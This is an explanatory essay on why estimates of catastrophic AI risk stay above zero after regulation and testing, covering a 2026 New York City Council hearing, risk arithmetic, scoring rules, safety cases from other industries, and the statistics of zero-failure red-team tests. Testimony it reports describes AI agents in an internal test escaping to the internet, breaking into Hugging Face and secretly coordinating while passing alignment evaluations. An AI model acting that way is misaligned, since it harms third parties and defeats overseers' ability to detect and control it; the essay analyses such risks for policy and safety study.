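# Why estimates of catastrophic AI risk stay above zero after regulation and testing, and what follows from the remaining risk

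## What it means to say that risk remains after safeguards

Residual risk is the probability that a specified harm will occur even with specified safeguards in place. Engineers use the term for machines, drugs and power stations. Researchers and forecasters now apply the idea to catastrophes that artificial intelligence might cause. Most of those who expect regulation and better testing to make such a catastrophe less likely still put its probability above zero. The rules they have in mind include requirements that developers test models before release and report incidents and test results. Some would also have governments license developers or limit AI development.

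### The New York hearing

On October 5, 2026, the New York City Council questioned AI researchers and company staff at its first hearing of all 51 members since 2022. Three of the witnesses had left leading AI companies. Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the council that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in human extinction. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reported that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, said that people's ability to notice misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) is already poor and about to get much worse, according to Gioino (2026) in *It’s ‘more likely than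 not’ humanity loses control*.

The New York City Council was considering ten bills. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) described the package before the hearing. The bills would require AI systems sold in the city to pass outside validation and have a kill switch. They would also pay whistleblowers who report violations and let residents sue when they are harmed by a jailbroken tool (one whose user has bypassed its built-in limits).

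Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent staff to answer questions at a New York City Council hearing. Most were policy specialists, according to a list published that morning in Chen (2026), *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. The exception was Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". None of the four could give a number. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered "I don't know" and said it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because no such level was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to the Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast as *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026).

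People inside the companies sometimes give numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate, which CBS News reported under the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, reported in its newsletter "AISN #81" (September 2026) that the estimate covered the next decade. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, so the estimate is mostly about systems that do not exist yet.

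These figures are not a fair sample of expert opinion. Coxon resigned over the danger he described and testified voluntarily, while Turner, who left over a military contract, testified under subpoena. Company staff have reasons to avoid giving a percentage that could be quoted. The figures are more useful here as examples, because each omits something a listener would need in order to use it.

### From baseline to residual

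Baseline risk is the probability of the same harm, over the same period, without the safeguards. How much of it a safeguard takes away depends on three quantities. Coverage is the share of the baseline risk that comes from actors and systems the safeguard applies to. Compliance is the share of that covered risk that comes from actors who actually follow the safeguard. Mitigation effectiveness is the fraction of the risk that the safeguard removes where it applies and is followed. Together they give the basic relation:

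residual risk = baseline risk × (1 − coverage × compliance × effectiveness)

As a hypothetical example, suppose the baseline risk is 10% and a safeguard has 80% coverage, 90% compliance and 70% effectiveness. Actors outside the safeguard's coverage account for 2 percentage points of the risk, and covered actors who don't comply account for another 0.8. The other 7.2 points come from actors who comply, and the safeguard removes 70% of that, leaving 2.16. The total remaining risk is 4.96%, about half the baseline. Even if the safeguard worked perfectly wherever actors complied, 2.8% would remain. If the baseline is above zero, the remaining risk is zero only when coverage, compliance and effectiveness are all 100%.

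The relation is a simplification. Probabilities from separate sources add up exactly only when the events exclude each other, though the error is small when the probabilities are small. Two independent 5% risks, for example, combine to 9.75%, not 10%. A more serious problem is that the formula treats the uncovered part of the risk as fixed. A strict rule in one place could increase that part by pushing developers to move elsewhere or by letting less careful ones take the lead.

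The hearing included an example of each factor. Introduction 2602, the outside-validation bill, applies before anyone may market, sell or deploy a system. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Jeff Tomkowitz (2026) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that the bill does not separate tiers of risk and could catch widely used, low-risk tools. He was arguing about cost, but his point also applies to coverage, meaning the share of the risk that a rule reaches, not the share of products. A rule could reach every customer-service chatbot in New York and cover almost none of the risk of a catastrophe. Kokotajlo told the council about AI agents that reached the open internet during an internal OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule that takes effect at sale or deployment would probably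 not have applied to that test. A city's rules are also limited because the technology crosses borders, as Broadband Breakfast noted of state laws.

Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI did not comply with a subpoena to appear, Stan reported, and Menin planned to go to court. Turning up to answer questions is a much lighter demand than submitting a model for outside validation.

Effectiveness is the hardest of the three to know. According to testimony by Kokotajlo that Gioino quoted, the agents in the OpenAI test had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" but coordinated in secret, and OpenAI took days to find out. If that account is right, the company used a safeguard that gave it little protection in this case. The delay also matters for the proposed kill switch, because people would use it only after noticing a problem.

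### A degree of belief

The "one in three" estimate does not come from counting past cases. An insurer who gives a driver a 5% chance of an accident this year can use the accident records of thousands of similar drivers. There are no such records for AI takeovers. The world has only one history, it contains no takeover so far, and the systems that worry the witnesses differ from the ones people have already used.

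A probability for an event like this is a degree of belief. It measures how confident a person is that the event will happen, given what they know, on a scale from 0 (certain it will not) to 1 (certain it will). A standard way to interpret the number is to compare the event with a lottery. Someone who believes an event is 10% likely should be indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if they draw a red ball at random from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of them red. The comparison works less well for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the prize, but the scale is the same.

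Two well-informed people can hold different degrees of belief without either having made an arithmetic mistake. Nor would one outcome settle who was right. Turner put the chance of no takeover at two in three, so the absence of a takeover would not show that the other estimates were wrong. Forecasters can earn trust by making hundreds of predictions and showing that events they called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time. Such records exist for elections and inflation, but they are only weak evidence of skill at forecasting an event that has never occurred.

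Evidence can and should change these estimates, and someone who thinks a takeover is almost impossible has to explain away the same incidents as everyone else. But the estimates are still rough, and "roughly one in three" and "more than 10%" are sensible ways to state them. Dwyer's "I don't know" is true as a statement about frequencies, as it would be for anyone, but it is incomplete as a statement about belief, because someone who doesn't know the answer can usually still say whether one in a million would be too low.

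### Event, period, condition

A probability of "AI catastrophe" means little until someone says which event, by when, and under what assumptions.

Researchers use very different thresholds for catastrophe, including harm to 50 people, the death of 10% of humanity (more than 800 million people), and extinction. Any event that meets a higher threshold also meets the lower ones, so a consistent forecaster cannot give a more severe outcome a higher probability than a milder one. The same person can therefore give 30% for the mildest outcome and 1% for extinction without contradiction.

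Loss of control does not fit neatly into that sequence. Humanity might lose control of AI systems and survive, and a terrorist might use a fully obedient AI system to kill millions. Coxon says that losing control is "more likely than not" and that extinction "could" follow, but he gives no probability for extinction. His figure cannot be compared with Hubinger's, which is about the death of all humans, without knowing the probability Coxon would give to extinction following a loss of control.

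The period an estimate covers matters just as much. If a risk has a constant probability p each year, the probability of at least one occurrence in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over a century, a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 9.5%, and a risk of 1% a year to about 63%. Hubinger's 10% over a decade corresponds to a little over 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly, and would grow to about 65% over a hundred years at the same rate. But the rate may well not stay constant. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated around the years when systems first become more capable than their overseers, and on that view it is a mistake to extend a ten-year figure to a century. Turner's "roughly one in three" has no end date in the quoted words, so it can't be converted to an annual rate or to a different period.

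A conditional forecast gives a probability on the assumption that some other event or policy occurs. Coxon's forecast is loosely conditional because it assumes "the current path," which already includes company safety testing and some state law. The figure is therefore a residual risk with respect to the safeguards that exist today, and a baseline risk with respect to the bills that the council was considering. Because the same number can be either, a residual risk has to come with a list of the safeguards it assumes.

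Risk estimates that don't state which safeguards they assume can hide large disagreements. One forecaster might think strict international rules have a 25% chance of being adopted, and put the risk of catastrophe at 4% with them and 12% without. The overall estimate is then 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 12%, or 10%. A second forecaster might think the rules would achieve nothing and put the risk at 10% either way. The two give the same overall estimate but disagree sharply about whether the rules are worth having, which is the question a lawmaker cares about.

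### Safety as acceptable risk

The practice of discussing the risk that remains after safeguards comes from engineering. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which two international standards bodies publish for people who write safety standards, treats safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, not from all risk, so a circular saw can meet its standard and still be able to cut off a finger.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) builds on the Guide because the Guide defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The more general standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes business opportunities as well as injuries. In the paper, mitigation means reducing risk until it is acceptable, and only measures that reduce harm count. Insurance does not count, because it shifts the cost of an accident without making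 the accident less likely. Residual risk in this tradition is the risk that remains when someone decides to stop reducing it.

The Guide defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, whereas AI forecasters usually fix the severity in the definition of the event and give only a probability. A safeguard that cut the death toll of a disaster from two billion to one billion would greatly reduce risk by the Guide's definition, but it would not change a forecast for "the death of at least 10% of humanity", because both tolls exceed that threshold.

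In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Their paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, dates the method's formal introduction to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. AI researchers who have borrowed the method sometimes claim more than acceptable safety. The paper criticises one published framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. That claim is also much stronger than a safety case needs, or than engineers in other industries would normally try to defend.

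It is less clear how well the rest of the engineering approach carries over to general-purpose models. The approach starts from a product's intended use and foreseeable misuse, and a general-purpose model has no short list of either. Ziosi and colleagues judge the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, and find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. An estimate of residual risk based on a list of known hazards will leave out any hazard missing from that list.

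Dwyer's testimony was closer to this tradition than Menin's reaction suggests. Dwyer refused to give a number, but also said that companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. That is a demand for a safety case, and it includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The claim that the percentage doesn't matter is mistaken, because a strong case that people will keep control of a model is a case that the probability of losing control is low. A council that has to vote on safeguards is entitled to ask how low that probability is.

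## Why a coherent estimate does not reach zero

Forecasters who are careful with small probabilities avoid an estimate of zero, the lowest answer a company could have given the New York City Council. They do so partly because updating on evidence can never raise a probability of zero, and partly because risk calculations have often been based on mistakes.

### Zero and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a degree of belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

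odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a coin has heads on both sides. Heads is twice as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one, so each heads has a likelihood ratio of 2 and doubles the odds. Twenty heads in a row multiply the odds by 2²⁰, a little over a million, and bring the probability to about 51%. Someone who started at zero would stay there however many heads came up, because zero times any number is zero.

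The statistician Dennis Lindley used the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 except for matters of logic. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter to the Church of Scotland, in which he begged its leaders to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would have left a chance of perhaps one in a million that the moon is made of green cheese, so that astronauts returning with samples of cheese could change his mind. If a forecaster puts the probability of an AI takeover at zero, no evidence can raise it, including the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents or anything worse.

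The basic axioms of probability allow a zero. The rule against it is an extra requirement, which philosophers call regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out a betting argument for it. Anyone who gives an event zero probability should be willing to hand out free tickets that pay $1,000 if the event happens. They cannot gain by this and might lose. This argument is weaker than the standard one against incoherent beliefs, which shows a guaranteed loss, because it is debatable how bad a merely possible loss is.

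Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* discusses two further reasons for the rule. Confidence should match the strength of the evidence, and the evidence for a claim that might be false is never beyond dispute. An open-minded person should also leave room to be wrong. Tang also finds problems with every version of the rule. An infinitely fine dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting any particular point on the board, yet it hits one. It also seems odd to require people to doubt their own existence. These exceptions do little to justify putting the probability of AI catastrophe at zero. The dart example depends on dividing the board into infinitely many points, whereas a catastrophe is a broad event that could happen in many ways, and no one knows the future as directly as they know that they exist.

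### Scoring a wrong zero

Forecasting tournaments grade predictions with scoring rules, formulas that turn a probability and an outcome into a score. A rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic rule takes the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who had said 1% scores −4.6 and one who had said one in a million scores −13.8. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that a forecaster who had said zero scores minus infinity. No number of good forecasts can raise an average that includes that score. If the catastrophe does not occur, the forecaster who said 1% scores −0.01, only slightly below the 0 they would have scored by saying zero.

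Some critics find the logarithmic scoring rule's penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that happens excessive. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) replies that Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from past trials, also discourages assigning zero probability to anything possible. It recommends the logarithmic rule for rare events with serious consequences, such as a British drought for which water companies have not prepared.

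The Brier score, another common rule, penalizes a wrong forecast of zero much less. It squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so a wrong zero gets a penalty of 1, the maximum. The Brier score is also proper, but *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than any forecast above twice the true probability. For an event that happens one time in ten, a forecaster who says "never" will on average beat one who says 25%. *The problem with the Brier score* treats results like this as a reason not to trust the score.

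Even the logarithmic rule stops discouraging forecasts of zero if its penalty is capped. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, considers a version that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Under that version, a forecaster whose real estimate is below 0.001 can expect a slightly better score from reporting zero than from reporting the estimate.

Cromwell's rule and the logarithmic score are reasons to give a number above zero, but they don't help determine its size. One in a billion satisfies both, and so does Turner's one in three. So does an answer of 1% from a survey respondent who had a far smaller number in mind but found no easy way to enter it.

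### The chance that the argument is wrong

A more informative argument starts from where very small numbers come from. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. A decision-maker needs P(X), and the rules of probability connect the two:

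P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a million. Its readers think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk is 1% if it does. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.000001 × 0.999, or about 1 in a million, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and about ten elevenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Someone who wanted to lower the total would therefore do better to check the argument than to work on the risk it describes.

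Some reports call a catastrophe impossible, which makes P(X|A) zero but leaves the second term unchanged. Feakins and colleagues criticised one such claim, that there was no risk of cyberattack.

The second term matters only when the first is tiny. As Ord and colleagues note, a correction that doubles a risk of 0.001% would raise a risk of 10% only to 10.001%. Their argument therefore doesn't explain why Hubinger's estimate is above 10%. It applies to much lower estimates, including any future safety case that puts the chance of losing control of a model at one in a million.

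An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its background theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew about radioactive heating.

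Ord and colleagues give only indirect evidence of how often arguments fail. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. One statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Studies of hospital drug charts implied dose errors in 1–2% of cases. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

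Most of the errors in the two journals were rounding and transcription slips, which may not have affected the conclusions. Retractions are a better guide to serious flaws, but they miss bad papers that nobody challenges. One in 1,000 therefore looks optimistic for a single unreplicated paper, though it may be too pessimistic for a result that several independent teams have checked.

### The collider safety reports

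Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the planet. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, near New York, might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. An influential 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

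In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. When they corrected for this, they got an even lower upper limit on the risk, less than one in a trillion per year. Experts had overlooked the mistake for years, although as far as anyone can tell it made no difference to safety.

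*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider changed several times. In 1999, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could produce a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. A 2003 CERN report relied on the theory that such black holes would evaporate almost at once, but in 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it. CERN then commissioned a new analysis, which came out in 2008.

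In their 2008 analysis, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued first that small black holes would decay. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have exposed any danger. Even stable black holes without a charge would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or have long ago destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument offers protection if the previous one fails, the kind of structure that Ord and colleagues recommend.

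Johnson suggests that the rationale may have changed because researchers were working towards an answer they had already chosen, and quotes a senior CERN theorist who called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". But researchers honestly repairing an argument would look much the same from outside, and Johnson does not conclude that the collider is dangerous. Better evidence that experts miss things comes from 2007, when one of the collider's magnet units exploded in a test after four engineering reviews had failed to notice a simple imbalance of forces.

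The formula also shows how good an argument would have to be. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the second term must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw has to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. A physicist could reply that this risk is obviously lower, because most flaws would not affect the astronomical evidence, but neither side can measure it.

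### Predicted and observed accidents

Industries with accident records allow a rough check on whether calculated risks tend to be too low.

Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights was about one in a million by the managers' estimate and about 39% by the engineers'.

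Two losses give only a rough estimate of the loss rate. If every flight was equally risky, a standard 95% interval runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. This rules out 1 in 100,000 but does not distinguish 1 in 50 from 1 in 200.

The managers were confident partly because earlier flights had succeeded. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the engineers had not designed the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody fully understood the joint.

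*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) uses 30 years of flight experience to reconstruct the Space Shuttle's risk at different stages. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, but it fell by almost a factor of ten over the whole programme, mainly after the two accidents had exposed the main dangers. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares this reconstruction with earlier forecasts. The reconstructed risk on the first flight was about 1 in 12, while the forecasts had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. Just before the Challenger accident, the reconstructed risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. These ratios are only as accurate as the reconstruction, and analysts who already know which parts failed may give those parts too much weight.

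The reconstruction also includes a rule that made the Shuttle more dangerous. To comply with a federal directive, NASA stopped using Freon when it applied foam to the external tank. More debris then struck the spacecraft, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%.

Human error accounted for much of what the forecasts left out. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding drew on more than 50 failures of rockets, spacecraft and other large systems, and judged that human mistakes caused far more of them than faulty components did. In 1999, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a zero instead of a one in an exponent in the flight software, and several checks had missed the error. The researchers classified the causes themselves, but a forecast based on component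 failure rates would not include a typing error.

Rockets in general provide a bigger sample, with 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets failed about ten times as often as their known risks would explain, and the early American Atlas about three times as often. Delta, which engineers had developed from an existing rocket, failed almost exactly as often as its known risks would explain. The chance of failure typically halved over the first 40 flights or so because engineers fixed each fault after it had caused a failure, which is possible only when people survive the failure.

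The nuclear record is thinner. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first detailed risk analysis of its kind, put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. By 2014 there had been three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues see the fourfold difference as evidence that the study left out some risks. It had not allowed for the poor control-room instruments at Three Mile Island, and existing analyses did not cover the operators' errors at Chernobyl.

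Luck could also explain some of that difference. If the study's figure had been right for the whole world, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents. The count is uncertain because the three reactors that melted at Fukushima can be counted as one accident or three. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives 3 to 5 events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, which is a rate between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year. The prediction was for American reactors, so Three Mile Island is the only one of these accidents that tests it directly.

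Reforms after these accidents helped. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) finds that incidents at civil nuclear sites have become less frequent since the 1970s. Three Mile Island led to full-scale control-room simulators and risk models for individual plants, and moderate accidents became less frequent afterwards. The overall frequency of incidents fell after Chernobyl. But neither set of reforms removed the possibility of extreme accidents, which account for much of the total damage.

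Civil aviation has far more data and a much better record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell nearly 40-fold, from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Certification, accident investigation, rules on pilot training, and better engines and instruments all contributed, though it is hard to say how much each did.

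The second of those periods includes both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft in 2017 under rules that require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which usually means about one in a billion per flight hour. By the second crash the MAX had made very roughly half a million flights, so its observed crash rate was around four per million flights, many times that of other modern airliners.

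In both accidents, a flight-control program called MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unintended activation of MCAS, so it rated the hazard as less serious than "catastrophic" and the one-in-a-billion standard did not apply. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's tests of this assumption had not simulated the other cockpit alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Two crashes are a tiny sample, but investigators could identify their shared cause. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and it returned to service with software that compares two sensors.

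These cases are not a random sample either, because people investigate disasters but rarely forecasts that turned out too pessimistic. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the missing risks range from about the same size as the known ones to ten times larger. Four or five times is common when a team builds something new under deadline and budget pressure. For systems with a long and stable record, they suggest adding nothing. Frontier AI development looks much more like the new systems, but the multiplier can't be applied directly because it scales a risk that engineers have already calculated from known failures, and nobody has such a calculation for an AI takeover.

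### Objections

The formula applies to every technology and every trivial act, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster. Holding on to it is just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. But researchers have described possible mechanisms by which AI could cause a disaster, and the agents in the OpenAI test displayed parts of one. If AI could also prevent other catastrophes, such as pandemics, then doing without it is risky too, and an argument that a ban would be safe could also contain a flaw.

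A more serious objection is that P(X|not A) is a guess. The table keeps the calculated risk at one in a million and varies the other two inputs.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 0.01% | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in a million | 11 in a million | 101 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in a million | 101 in a million | 1,001 in a million |

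The totals differ by a factor of almost 1,000, so the formula gives a reason to doubt the original figure but no precise replacement. Safeguards at least have a natural reference point in the baseline risk. If the argument that they work is wrong, the risk will usually be somewhere between the calculated residual risk and that baseline. Suppose the baseline is 5% and the residual risk calculated in a safety case is 0.01%. Reviewers think there is a 10% chance that the case is unsound, and assume that the safeguards would then achieve nothing. The total is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.51%, which is roughly 50 times the figure in the safety case and a tenth of the baseline. The 5% is still a guess, but anyone who claims that safeguards reduce the risk already needs some view of the baseline.

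Doubt about an argument raises a very small estimate because almost any alternative is higher. By the same reasoning, it should lower an estimate close to 100%, since an argument that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity could be flawed too.

Ord and colleagues accept that their own paper might be mistaken. In their main example, doubt about a report raises the estimated risk from one in a billion to one in a million. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, 100 times the report's estimate.

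Some tiny probabilities can be trusted. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, a ticket has a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of matching all six, and operators rely on such figures to run their business. Applying the formula leaves this number almost unchanged. If the calculation is wrong because the machine favours certain balls, a player who does not know which ones is about as likely to win as before, so P(X|not A) is close to P(X|A). Lotteries also sell millions of tickets and hold frequent draws, so a serious error in the odds would soon show up in the number of winners. If a developer calculated a one in a million chance of an AI catastrophe, a flaw in the argument could hide a much larger risk, and there would be no comparable record of outcomes to reveal it.

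## What a test with no failures can show

Developers have no past AI catastrophes to count, but they can test a model before they release it. They might send it several hundred requests for help with something dangerous and see how often it complies. The best outcome is a clean result, with no observed failures. A clean result puts an upper limit on how often the model fails, and the limit depends on the number of trials. For rare failures, that limit is usually too high to be very reassuring.

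### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of prompts, and each prompt is an independent trial. The probability of getting through n prompts without a harmful answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what the tester believed beforehand, so the rule does not establish that this probability is 95%.

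Drug-safety specialists use the rule when a side effect does not appear in a trial. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a seizure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that when this upper limit is used to label drugs, a side effect that nobody saw in the trials can be listed as more frequent than it really is. 3/n is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the real rate may be far lower.

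*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Zero harmful answers to those prompts puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, and zero harmful answers on all of them would lower the limit to 0.14%, or about 1 in 700. A model that failed at that rate would still give 1,400 harmful answers in a million conversations.

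The same formula gives the chance that a flawed model passes. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a model has a 59% chance of a clean result on 520 prompts and a 12% chance on 2,100. Getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts. Kaur calls this chance of passing the probability of "false certification", which is easily misread as the probability that a model has that failure rate given that it passed.

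All of these figures assume independent trials, but the prompts in real test sets are rarely independent. They often come in families of variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

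The count is often hard to recover from developers' reports. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that developers had published. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither number can be used directly in the rule of three. If a developer reports "0%" without a denominator or rounding rule, there may still have been failures, since 4 failures in 1,000 also round to 0%.

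### An old problem in aviation software

Engineers ran into these limits decades ago, when aircraft makers began to trust computers with flight control. In the 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion 10-hour flights. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so testers would wait 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

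Fixing bugs during testing does not help much, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. For one program from a NASA experiment, Butler and Finelli extended the observed trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about 3 times in 10 billion hours. But the teams might make similar mistakes, which could raise the rate of joint failure to 1 in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would then have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers could easily conclude that the versions were independent.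 Several experiments had already disproved independence where joint failures were common, but testing cannot confirm it at the low failure rates an aircraft requires.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone should believe after a clean test. They began with an observer who knows nothing about the program and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give the program the following chance of running for a further t hours without one:

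t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. It has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million hours.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point. They therefore also asked how confident an engineer would have to be before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program had a 50% chance of running for a million hours. In their example, the engineer had to start at about 46%, so the test added about four percentage points.

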